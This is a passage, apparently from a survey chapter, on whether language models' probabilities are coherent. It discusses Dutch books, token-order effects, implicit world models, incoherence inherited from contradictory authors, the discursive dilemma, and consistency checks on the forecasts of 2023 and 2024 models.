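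That doesn't contradict the chain rule, because Wagner and colleagues had to use an instruction to ask the left-to-right models to fill in the blanks. Each request was a new context, like the two questions about rain, so coherence over strings didn't apply. Some of the discrepancy may also come from models misunderstanding the task. But the statistical test was lenient in one respect, since it looked for differences that lean to one side, so large errors that balanced out would have passed.

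Diffusion language models have made the problem current again. They start from a text of blanks and can fill in the tokens in any order, or several at once. Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, compares two orders for a pair of tokens a and b:

log q(a) + log q(b | a) − log q(b) − log q(a | b)

This is zero for every pair of tokens if the two orders agree. Its average, when the model fills in *a* first, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions that the two orders produce. Kim sees no architectural reason for the divergence to be zero, but proves that it would be zero for a model that was trained on every pattern of blanks and reached the exact minimum of the loss, because both orders would then reproduce the distribution of the data. The orders disagree because the model falls short of that minimum, for instance because its capacity is limited or training did not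 cover some patterns.

A user of a diffusion model has to pick a rule for the order in which tokens are filled in. *DUEL* (2026) points out that the same trained network yields a different distribution for each rule. Once the rule is fixed, there is one distribution over finished texts, and bets priced from it can't be combined into a sure loss.

### The same text in another order

The chain rule works in any order, so a model could also learn to predict text from the last token to the first. With perfect training, it would give every text the same probability as a left-to-right model. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested how close real training comes to this. They trained 27 models with the GPT-2 architecture on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, using three sizes and three token orders (forward, backward, and one fixed scrambled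 order), with three random starting points for each combination.

Earlier comparisons often scored models on different strings, for example because they left out the start-of-text marker or built a new vocabulary for reversed text. Luo and colleagues gave every model the same tokens and compared perplexities on 9,413 new passages. The gap in this table is the average difference in perplexity divided by the standard deviation of that difference across passages.

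| Parameters | Forward and backward: correlation | Forward and backward: gap | Forward and scrambled: correlation | Forward and scrambled: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 0.995 | 0.19 | 0.889 | 2.38 |
| 355 million | 0.995 | 0.42 | 0.930 | 2.06 |
| 774 million | 0.995 | 0.67 | 0.957 | 2.15 |

Forward models predicted slightly better than backward ones, and both predicted much better than scrambled ones. For the smallest models, the difference between forward and backward means little, because changing only the random starting point of a forward model produced a gap of 0.31. For the largest models, the same change produced a gap of 0.14, so the direction of reading clearly mattered.

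Each of the 27 models is coherent over strings, so their disagreement doesn't give a bettor a Dutch book against any one of them. It does show that models trained on the same data with the same strictly proper loss can end up with different distributions. Luo and colleagues trace the differences to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) draws on earlier tokens. In their models, attention favoured certain distances between tokens, and the pattern depended on the token order. These models are small by current standards, and larger ones may agree more closely, but the gap between forward and backward models grew with size over the range they tested.

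### Good predictions from an impossible map

A model can also predict text almost perfectly and still contradict itself about the world the text describes. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 encodes nothing about the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

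The main experiment used transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, which was mapped as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route was written as an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes from maps with slightly altered distances, and a third on random walks. Nearly 100% of the models' top predictions for the next turn were legal.

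The researchers then compared the model's continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead. The taxi's legal continuations are the same after either route, so the model should allow the same ones after both. They counted a continuation as allowed if the model gave each of its turns a probability above 1%. They also tested the models with detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with a random legal one.

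| Training routes | Same continuations after both routes | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 10% of turns replaced | Valid trips, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 5% | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from the random-walk model's directions. It had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them, and the map from those routes was much closer to the real one.

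Like any other left-to-right model, these models are coherent over strings, so nobody can make a Dutch book against bets on the directions they will write. The contradictions appear when someone reads the directions as claims about streets. The researchers saw something similar in general-purpose language models of the time, using puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on a measure of whether it allowed the same further statements after both.

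A later study found a different cause for the errors of the taxi model trained on random walks. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the model. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited this activity to move the taxi's apparent position, the model's next turn usually changed to suit the new position. The errors came mostly from the model losing track of the taxi's position on the map.

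The model lost track of its position mainly in situations that training had hardly covered. Training rides started about nine moves from their destination, but the median distance was 32 in the test used to reconstruct the map. States at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 from the destination made up 0.1% of states in rides like those in training and 5.4% in the test. The excess-loss formula gives such states very little weight, so this is roughly where one would expect errors to persist. Strengthening the model's internal signal for the correct position raised the score for matching continuations from 0.52 to 0.69.

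An accurate map inside the model does not protect it from a bettor, who deals only with its outputs. The training data also mattered a great deal. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% of intersections to the same standard in the model trained on shortest routes and 17% in the model trained on altered distances, although these models' next turns were nearly always legal too.

### Orbits without gravity

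The taxi models were tested on the task they were trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues studied what a model carries over to a new task. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary orbits. Its predictions of position in new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variance.

They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. On five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's law. Three of the formulas contained only the mass of one body and no distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

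Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why a model can predict well while leaving out much about the game. When Vafa and colleagues trained models further to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, the reconstructed boards were often wrong but had the same legal next moves as the real ones. If two positions lead to the same distribution over next moves, confusing them does not increase log loss at that point in the game. The difference may matter several moves later, but the model can still recover it then from the list of moves.

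In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure on orbits partly to how the earlier experiment represented space. That experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise to the inputs during training, and varied the number of past positions given to the model. With only two positions, a linear readout of the model's internal activity recovered the gravitational force almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999. With 100, the readout recovered the shape of the ellipse just as well, but the force less precisely, with an R² of about 0.9.

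They did not repeat the test of training the model further on forces, so we don't know whether the model that saw two positions would have extended Newton's law to new systems. The model that fitted ellipses predicted future positions more accurately than the one that computed forces, so choosing between them by prediction error would have favoured the model that fitted ellipses. Their loss was squared error rather than log loss, but the implication for training is the same.

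## What models learn from authors who contradict each other

The lower bound above on the loss from incoherence assumes that the answers in the training text are consistent with each other. Real authors disagree, and log loss rewards a model for predicting what each of them will write. If a question's style gives a clue about who is writing, the best possible predictor of the text gives incoherent answers.

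### Two authors and two styles

Dragonevskiy proves this for a simple case. Two authors, each consistent, write equal amounts of text. One always says that a claim is true, for example that a certain diet works, and the other always says that it is false. Both use a casual and a formal style, but the believer writes casually with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and the doubter with probability (1 − ρ)/2. The number ρ measures how much style reveals about the author. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a casual text comes from the believer is

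½ × (1 + ρ)/2 ÷ [ ½ × (1 + ρ)/2 + ½ × (1 − ρ)/2 ] = (1 + ρ)/2.

A model that exactly minimizes log loss therefore gives the claim a probability of (1 + ρ)/2 in a casual context and (1 − ρ)/2 in a formal one. With ρ = 0.4, these probabilities are 70% and 30%. A bettor who buys a ticket on the diet at the formal price of 30 cents and sells one at the casual price of 70 cents keeps 40 cents whether or not the diet works.

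The theorem gives the guaranteed profit as ρ, the profit on one ticket each way. The paper's experiments use half that figure, which is the profit per unit of total stake. For ρ = 0.4, the halved figure is 0.20, which matches the distance to the nearest coherent answers, 50% and 50%.

Training would push a coherent model away from answering 50% in both styles, because doing so ignores what style reveals about the author and adds 0.082 nats of log loss per answer. If a grader instead scored the answers against the facts about the diet, 50% and 50% would beat 70% and 30% by 0.174 nats in total, whatever the facts were. This doesn't conflict with the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which applies when both answers are scored against the same outcome. In pretraining, each answer is scored against what that text's author wrote.

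The causes of incoherence in the previous section, such as limited capacity and rare contexts, should weaken as models and corpora grow. Incoherence from contradictory authors doesn't go away with scale, because a better predictor's answers come closer to 70% and 30%. It shrinks when most authors agree. If 90% of the text comes from believers and style is as informative as before, the two answers are 95% and 79%, and the guaranteed profit falls to 0.08.

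One could object that the model has made no mistake, because style is evidence about the author and a good reasoner uses evidence. Dragonevskiy accepts this as a description of the corpus. But a person who questions a finished model chooses the wording freely, and that choice is not evidence about whether the diet works. The training loss contains no information about which wordings users will treat as equivalent, so it can't train the model to ignore the difference. On this view, the fault lies in the mismatch between predicting text and answering questions. The reply seems right for questions about diets or history, but it is weaker for questions about the asker's own circumstances, since the way people write can be evidence about those.

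Dragonevskiy also measured gaps between question formats in small models, but acknowledges that finding a gap doesn't test the theorem, since the gap could have other causes.

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting sets of facts, such as two birth dates and two employers. They wrote up one set in the style of a newspaper and the other in the style of a novel, trained the language model LLaMA-2-7B further on both, and compared the probabilities it gave to the two versions. The model favoured the newspaper's version in 63.9% of plainly worded test sentences and in 64.8% of those written like a novel, so matching the novel's style did not make it switch to the novel's version.

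But the results behind that average varied widely. When the test sentences changed from plain to novelistic, the newspaper's share fell from 80.1% to 57.0% for birth dates and rose from 63.7% to 83.5% for university majors. The wording clearly mattered, but not in the direction we would expect from the theorem. After five passes over a small set of biographies, the model may also have been far from the exact minimum of the loss, and its pretraining still influenced its predictions. Li and colleagues suggest that it had learned there which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. When they attached invented newspaper names to the facts, the model's answers shifted toward the source that other texts supported.

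### One author per document

A longer context reveals more about its author than style alone. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) imagines an encyclopedia written by three types of author. The first type believes the statements on list A, the second believes those on a different list, B, and the third believes everything on both lists, even statements that contradict each other. Each type writes a third of the articles, and each article has a single author.

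Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten statements each and trained a small recurrent network on them without author labels. Of the articles the network produced, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. The network had also learned to distinguish the types of author, since a linear readout of its internal state at the fifth token of an article identified the type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for articles of the first type, 89% of its output came from list A alone.

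If the two lists are equally long and have nothing in common, the chance that an article's first statement comes from list B is 50%. After one statement from list A, the odds are two to one that the author believes only A, and the chance that the next statement comes from B drops to 17%. After five statements from A, it is about 1.5%. A model that predicts these articles well will therefore rarely contradict itself within one, but separate sessions can produce articles that contradict each other. Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect such a model as a whole to have a belief about any of the statements, and that only the authors it imitates have beliefs.

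Truth can act as a clue of this kind. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. In 2,913 news articles, annotators had marked about 2.1% of clear-cut event mentions as events that did not happen. Two mentions from the same article both had this mark about twice as often as expected by chance.

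If false statements cluster in the same documents, a model can lower its loss by inferring whether the current text is reliable. Suppose a document states two facts. With probability t both are correct, and otherwise both are replaced at random from a very long list of alternatives. A model that can infer from the first fact whether both are correct lowers its expected loss on the second by −t ln t − (1 − t) ln(1 − t) nats. This reduction is largest when t is one half, at 0.69 nats. Small transformers trained on text of this kind memorized the facts first. Much later, they developed an internal signal that separated true contexts from false ones, and then they assigned a lower probability to the memorized answer after a false statement.

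Llama-3-8B, a general-purpose model, shows the same sensitivity. Ravfogel and colleagues asked it to complete sentences about which language a person speaks. Putting two false sentences of the same kind in front, instead of two true ones, cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of 4.55, which would turn 60% into 13%. The person's language hasn't changed, so a bettor who can choose the preceding sentences can profit from the difference, as with the two styles.

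### Averaging the authors

Within a single context, disagreement between authors does not by itself make the model's probabilities incoherent. In the casual style, the model gives 70% to the diet working and 30% to it failing, which add up to 100%. The same holds for any number of coherent authors and any list of events, because a weighted average of coherent forecasts is coherent.

The average has to use the same weights for every question. Suppose believers mostly answer "Does the diet work?" and doubters mostly answer "Does the diet fail?" Then "yes" can be the usual answer to both, even though authors answering the same question never contradict each other, because the weights depend on who chose to answer each question.

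Averaging conditional probabilities with equal weights can also make them inconsistent with the other averages. Suppose one author gives rain a 90% chance and wind, if it rains, a 90% chance, while another gives 10% for each. The averages are 50% for rain and 50% for wind if it rains, which imply a 25% chance of rain and wind together. But the authors' own probabilities for the two together are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. The correct conditional probability is therefore 41% divided by 50%, or 82%. It is higher than 50% because rain is a reason to give more weight to the author who expected it.

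All this assumes that a trained model reproduces the authors' shares. Krestnikov (2026) tested this assumption in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training transformers from scratch on mathematics problems. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copies frequencies should give the correct solution as much probability as all the wrong solutions the error generator could produce combined.

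When half of the training solutions were correct and the other half all followed one systematic false rule, the models chose between the two roughly evenly. They preferred the correct solution in 43.5% to 48.8% of comparisons, and in 46.7% to 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, preferred it in 49.3% to 50.7% of comparisons. When the false rule supplied 60% of the training solutions, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and when it supplied 80%, they preferred it in 90%.

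The correct solution did a little better against random errors, holding 59.0% of the probability in a model with 86 million parameters. Comparing the correct answer with each wrong answer separately makes this preference look much larger. If ten different wrong answers share half of the probability equally, each has 5%, and the correct answer beats every one of them even in a model that only copies frequencies. Krestnikov relied on such comparisons in an earlier version of the work and withdrew several of its claims after measuring the whole set of errors. In an exception to the main result, the correct solution held 55.6% against a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in each problem. Still, log loss did little here to favour the truth over a consistent error.

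### The discursive dilemma

Copying the authors' shares leads to trouble when someone turns the probabilities into verdicts. Suppose that three authors review a restaurant:

| | The food is good | The prices are low | The food is good and the prices are low |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second author | Yes | No | No |
| Third author | No | Yes | No |
| Share saying yes | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
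| Majority verdict | Yes | Yes | No |

Each author is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict one another. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It can arise whenever people vote separately on each of three or more logically connected statements.

The shares in the table are coherent as probabilities because they are an equal mixture of three consistent authors, so no Dutch book exists against them. A model that always gives the more probable answer, however, outputs yes, yes and no. If those answers are treated as probabilities of 1, 1 and 0, a bettor can make a guaranteed profit of 1/3. A model that exaggerates less, turning two-thirds into 80% and one-third into 20%, still allows a guaranteed profit of 0.13.

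Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, looked for the dilemma in trained models. Their corpora used an artificial language in which every sentence ranks one of 200 items above or below another, like statements about who is taller. The texts came from 120 simulated societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors, each with a consistent ranking of some or all of the items. The societies varied in how much their authors agreed on. In half of them, authors could compare any two items they had ranked, while in the other half they could compare only items close together in their ranking, which left readers to infer the rest.

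The researchers trained a T5 model, which fills in blanks in a text, from scratch on each corpus. To find the model's probability for a statement, they blanked out the word for "above" or "below" and read off its prediction. They compared this with the vote share, in which an author counts as 1 if for the statement, 0 if against it, and ½ if unable to express a view.

The two agreed well on statements about which more than two-thirds of the authors could express a view. The mean squared difference there was between 0.010 and 0.024, depending on the society, which corresponds to a typical gap of 10 to 15 percentage points. When no author could express a view, the mean squared difference was between 0.117 and 0.197. Part of that larger gap may reflect good inference, since a model that works out an unstated comparison should move its probability away from ½.

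Some models violated up to one in five of the transitivity constraints that Betz and Richardson tested. Across the societies, the rate of violations in the models correlated at 0.54 with the rate in the vote shares. Betz and Richardson take this as strong evidence that the models inherited the dilemma from their authors. Models were also less coherent when the authors disagreed more and when the corpus left more to inference.

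Betz and Richardson's test is stricter than a test for Dutch books, though. For example, the statements that Ann is taller than Bo, Bo is taller than Cy, and Cy is taller than Ann can't all be true, so coherent probabilities for them add up to at most 2. Betz and Richardson use a rule from fuzzy logic, which counts a violation whenever the two lowest probabilities add up to more than 1. A different two of three authors can easily support each statement, which gives each a probability of 2/3. These probabilities break the fuzzy rule but are coherent. The proportion of constraints that would let a bettor win for certain may therefore be well below one in five.

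Unstated comparisons can create a Dutch book. Suppose every author ranks Ann above Bo and Bo above Cy, but no one compares Ann with Cy because they are too far apart. The vote shares for "Ann is above Bo", "Bo is above Cy" and "Cy is above Ann" are then 1, 1 and ½, where the ½ reflects the lack of votes. A bettor who sells a $1 ticket on each statement at these prices collects $2.50. At most two of the statements can be true, so the bettor pays out at most $2 and is guaranteed a profit of at least $0.50, or about $0.17 per ticket. A model that copies what people say without drawing the conclusions they leave out will be incoherent in this way even if the authors agree about everything.

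Disagreement has the same effect only when combined with some further error, and the experiments suggest that overconfidence is one such error. Most of the pretrained models gave probabilities further from ½ than the vote shares were. The exceptions were models trained on many authors who strongly disagreed.

### Training on a model's own text

Betz and Richardson also reduced the violations without adding a consistency rule to the training. At each of 600 steps, they prompted the model with statements to which it gave high probability and let it continue the text. From the continuations to which the model assigned the highest probability, they kept the well-formed sentences, blanked out the word for "above" or "below" in each, and trained the model to fill in the blank.

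This lowered the rate of transitivity violations from roughly 15% to less than 4% in societies with 15 authors, much disagreement and limited comparisons. Training for the same number of steps on sentences from the original corpus brought no comparable improvement. The models' probabilities moved closer to ½ at first but then moved away again, so the models were not just assigning 50% to everything.

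The procedure probably works because it connects written arguments with direct answers, which pretraining leaves separate. The simulated authors' texts contained many short arguments, so the model had learned to write a conclusion after its premises. Sometimes it wrote a conclusion to which it gave a low probability when asked directly. Training on that conclusion alone then raised this probability towards the one that the premises supported. The loss function did not change, but the new training text contained consequences that the original authors had left out.

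A second study, Betz and Richardson's *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), used more tests of coherence. They trained 60 T5 models on corpora from societies of 15 authors, then trained each model further on its own text mixed with some of the original corpus, in four separate runs of 300 steps. They measured most violations of coherence as the mean squared difference between two quantities that should be equal, over about a thousand sampled cases.

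| Rule | What it requires | After pretraining | After training on own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | A statement and its negation have probabilities adding up to 1 | Satisfied | No change |
| Commutation | The order of two preceding statements makes no difference | Poor | Better |
| Multiplication | P(x given y) × P(y) = P(y given x) × P(x) | Poor | Better |
| Transitivity | A conclusion is at least as probable as the product of its two premises' probabilities | Over 15% of cases violated in some models | Better |
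| Reflexivity | A statement has probability 1 directly after itself | Poor | No improvement |
| Entailment | A statement has probability 1 after premises that imply it | Poor | No improvement on average |

The models' success on the first rule means little. In this language, replacing "above" with "below" negates a statement, so the probabilities of a statement and its negation come from one prediction of the same word. They add up to 1 as long as the model expects either "above" or "below". The failure on reflexivity may mean just as little, because the models almost never saw a repeated statement in training.

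The failure on entailment is more interesting. It came mostly from conclusions that a model had given a probability near zero before it read the premises. For other conclusions, the probability after the premises was close to 1. (The transitivity rule in the table is again stricter than coherence requires, as the authors acknowledge.)

Betz and Richardson then trained the models on a statement that contradicted something all the original authors had agreed on. Models that also kept training on their own text accepted the statement and stayed about as coherent as before. Models that trained on the statement alone became much less coherent, as did models that trained on it together with a fixed record of their earlier answers. With the fixed record, the measures of transitivity violation more than quadrupled.

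These results come from small models and a language with almost no grammar. The items in the 2022 experiments also had no true ranking, only opinions about it, so the experiments can't show whether the models became more accurate as they became more coherent. Greater coherence doesn't guarantee greater accuracy, because a model that infers the consequences of a mistake will spread the mistake to other answers.

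### Should a text predictor be coherent?

If the best predictor of a contradictory corpus gives incoherent answers, those answers are not obviously irrational. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between being irrational and being arational. Something is irrational if it fails to meet a standard that applies to it, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and arational if no such standard applies to it, as with a toaster.

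They argue that a model with only pretraining is arational too. Its internal states count as correct to the extent that they help predict the training text, which is full of contradictions. Even an accurate internal picture of the world would be correct, in this sense, only because it helps with prediction. Human beliefs aim at the truth about a world that contains no contradictions, so people have a reason to make their beliefs consistent even when their evidence conflicts.

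On their account, post-training can change a model's status. If developers reward truthful answers, truth becomes part of what the model's internal states are for. Joyce's argument that people should be coherent for the sake of accuracy then applies to the model too. Connecting a model to the world through a camera might have the same effect. So might training it on text that developers selected for being true, though text that only happened to be true would not be enough.

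Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which is sometimes false. Unless the reward is also a proper scoring rule, it may make coherence desirable without pushing the model's probabilities towards coherence.

Their description of pretraining also goes too far when they expect that sufficiently incoherent text could lead a model to give more than 50% both to a claim and to its negation. As the diet example showed, that can happen if different people answer the two questions. But when the same consistent authors answer both, a model that copies them gives probabilities that add up to 1, however much they disagree. So contradictions in a corpus don't by themselves excuse a model's incoherence.

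Incoherent answers are hard to diagnose in a model that has gone through both stages of training. The model may be falling short of a standard that now applies to it, or it may still be predicting its contradictory training text well. Hofweber and colleagues propose to separate these explanations by pretraining models on text whose coherence the researchers control. They report that in a companion study of this kind, the model's probabilities followed the degree of incoherence in the training data, and they think this largely favours the view that norms of rationality affect models. However, a model that simply matched the share of authors who made each claim would produce the same pattern.

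## Consistency checks on forecasts of real events

Testers can limit the influence of contradictory authors in the training text by asking about events that have not happened yet. The text may contain predictions about the next World Cup, but it can't contain the result, so a model has to work out a probability instead of recalling an answer. As with any test of coherence, testers can score the answers before anyone knows the result.

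### The first tests

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looks for mistakes in AI systems that outperform people, where nobody knows the right answers. It first tests Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human and rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or reflecting a board makes no difference to the game if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Yet in 20.2% of 200,000 such positions, the engine's ratings of the equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05, and in 0.09% by more than 0.5. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

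The language models of 2023 were poor forecasters and often contradicted themselves. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. They asked each one several times and took the median answer. This table gives the share of cases in which the consistency violation was larger than 0.2.

| Check | Size of the violation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
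| Negation | How far the probabilities of an event and its negation are from adding up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Largest gap between answers to different wordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the order they should follow | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | Square root of the gap between P(A given B) × P(B) and P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

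The monotonicity check used quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who will have climbed Everest by 2025, 2028 and so on up to 2040.

GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on every check except Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex checks may keep exposing failures even as models improve. But the high failure rate on Bayes' rule is partly due to how they measured it. Their measure takes a square root, so a gap of 0.04 between the two products counts as a failure, whereas the negation check allows an error of 0.20.

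Random variation, measured by asking exactly the same question four times, accounted for less than 20% of the large paraphrase violations.

They also tried to reduce negation violations with a prompt that told the model to write down the opposite of the question first and then answer both. GPT-4's large negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and its violations of Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each rise amounts to about five cases, so they are weak evidence of harm, but there is no sign that the improvement extended to these other checks.

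### From news stories to related questions

Paleka and colleagues, whose logarithmic arbitrage score appeared earlier, automated this kind of test and extended it to ten checks. Their procedure has five steps.

1. **Collect base questions.** They took 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold and had language models write another 2,621 from news articles. All of them resolved between May and August 2024, after the training data of every model in the test ended. An article mostly reports things that happened, so questions based on it tend to have the answer "yes". To offset this, a model wrote variants about other countries, companies or people, and a search tool looked up the outcomes.
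2. **Build tuples.** GPT-4o turned the base questions into tuples, which are small sets of logically related questions. Where a tuple needed several base questions, a model rated how sensible the combination was, and the researchers kept the best 200 of 2,000 for each check. This spared the forecasters questions such as how Sri Lanka's rice harvest affects the value of SpaceX.
3. **Verify the tuples.** A further call to a model rejected tuples that did not have the intended logical structure, for example because the detailed rules for a question and its supposed negation left a gap between them.
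4. **Ask each question separately.** The forecaster never saw the rest of the tuple.
5. **Score the answers.** The researchers compared them with the law of probability that the tuple was built to test.

The ten checks are below, with "B if A" standing for the conditional question "If A happens, will B?"

| Check | Questions | What coherence requires |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
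| Paraphrase | A; A in other words | The two probabilities are equal |
| Consequence | A; B, which must happen if A does | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| And | A; B; A and B | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Or | A; B; A or B | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) |
| And-or | A; B; A and B; A or B | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
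| But | A; B but not A; A or B | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Conditional | A; B if A; A and B | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | A; B if A; C if A and B; all three | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(all three) |
| Expected evidence | A; B; A if B; A if not B | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) |

Because the process is automated, a coherent forecaster can fail a check if a model misstates a negation and the verifying model misses the error. Fluri and colleagues avoided some of these errors by checking machine-written questions by hand, but they had far fewer questions.

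### A conditional check, worked through

Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that the central bank will cut interest rates next month, a 60% chance that the currency will fall if the bank cuts rates, and a 40% chance of both a cut and a fall. The first two answers imply a 30% chance of both, so the three answers are incoherent.

In the imagined market behind the logarithmic arbitrage score, a trader can move all three prices. If the bank does not cut rates, the conditional question is void and the trader neither gains nor loses on it. Write a, b and c for the three answers in the order given. The largest gain the trader can guarantee is

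−2 ln( √(abc) + √((1 − ab)(1 − c)) ),

which for these answers is 0.011. This is the earlier formula for two wordings of one question, with ab as one answer and c as the other. To get this gain, the trader moves the prices to 53.5%, 65.2% and 34.8%.

| Outcome | Gain on the cut | Gain on a fall if there is a cut | Gain on both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut and fall | 0.0668 | 0.0826 | −0.1383 | 0.0111 |
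| Cut, no fall | 0.0668 | −0.1383 | 0.0826 | 0.0111 |
| No cut | −0.0715 | 0 | 0.0826 | 0.0111 |

### How much incoherence counts as failure

An election model shouldn't be rejected just because it gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Paleka and colleagues therefore count a tuple as a failure only if its score is at least 0.01, so the interest-rate example narrowly fails. A score of 0.01 is roughly what a forecaster gets for giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation.

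The threshold allows less error near 0 and 1 because log loss penalizes errors more heavily there. Answers of 1% and 5% to two wordings of one question differ by only four percentage points, but they score 0.016 and fail the check.

The second measure, which the paper calls the frequentist metric, starts from an ideal forecaster who simulates the world many times and reports how often each event occurred. If this forecaster runs a fresh set of simulations for every question, even these answers will be slightly incoherent. The measure compares a model's error with the error expected from such sampling. For answers p and r to a question and its negation, it is

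|p + r − 1| / √( p(1 − p) + r(1 − r) + 0.001 ),

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. A tuple fails if the result is above 0.129. With 400 simulations per question, chance would produce an error that large about 1% of the time. Answers of 50% and 59% score 0.128 and pass, while 50% and 60% score 0.143 and fail.

Paleka and colleagues chose 400 to make the two thresholds agree, not because any model's answers vary by that amount. A model whose answers vary more than this from run to run will often fail, even if its average answers are coherent.

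### What the 2024 models did

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and other 2024 models, most of them both with and without instructions to reason before answering. Nearly all forecasters answered 500 tuples for each check. The table gives the failure rates of o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, under the 0.01 threshold. It also gives the correlation, across forecasters, between the average arbitrage score on a check and the Brier score on the base questions. Lower is better for both scores, so a positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

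| Check | o1-mini failures, website questions | o1-mini failures, news questions | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And-or | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
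| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

These failures are large. On the website questions, o1-mini's average score for negation was 0.07, about what a forecaster would get by answering 63% to both a question and its negation. Random variation alone is an unlikely explanation, because if the answers were all around 50%, each would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points to produce a failure rate of 58%.

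The low failure rates for "consequence" and "and" are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, because those checks accept a range of answers. A forecaster passes "consequence" just by putting two probabilities in the right order.

Paleka and colleagues also wrote 900 questions that resolve by or in 2028 and built 3,000 tuples from them. GPT-4o, reasoning before it answered, failed the consistency check on 49% of the negation tuples and 66% of the conditional ones. The accuracy of those forecasts can't be measured until the questions resolve.

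### Does coherence go with accuracy?

The conditional check correlates most strongly with accuracy, at 0.92 and 0.71. But negation, perhaps the most obvious check, correlates negatively with accuracy on the news questions.

Each correlation uses a small sample of at most 14 forecasters, and several of these are the same model with and without written reasoning. Even if we treat them as independent, the 95% interval for the correlation of −0.36 runs from about −0.75 to 0.21, so there may be no relationship. The interval for the correlation of 0.92 runs from about 0.76 to 0.97, so that correlation is clearly positive.

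Paleka and colleagues note that the positive correlations may arise simply because better models are better at both forecasting and consistency. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, the exam benchmark, and got 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The correlations for the arbitrage score, averaged over all ten checks, are only slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49. Those for the frequentist measure are 0.85 and 0.66. General ability could plausibly account for much of the link between consistency and accuracy, though perhaps not all of it.

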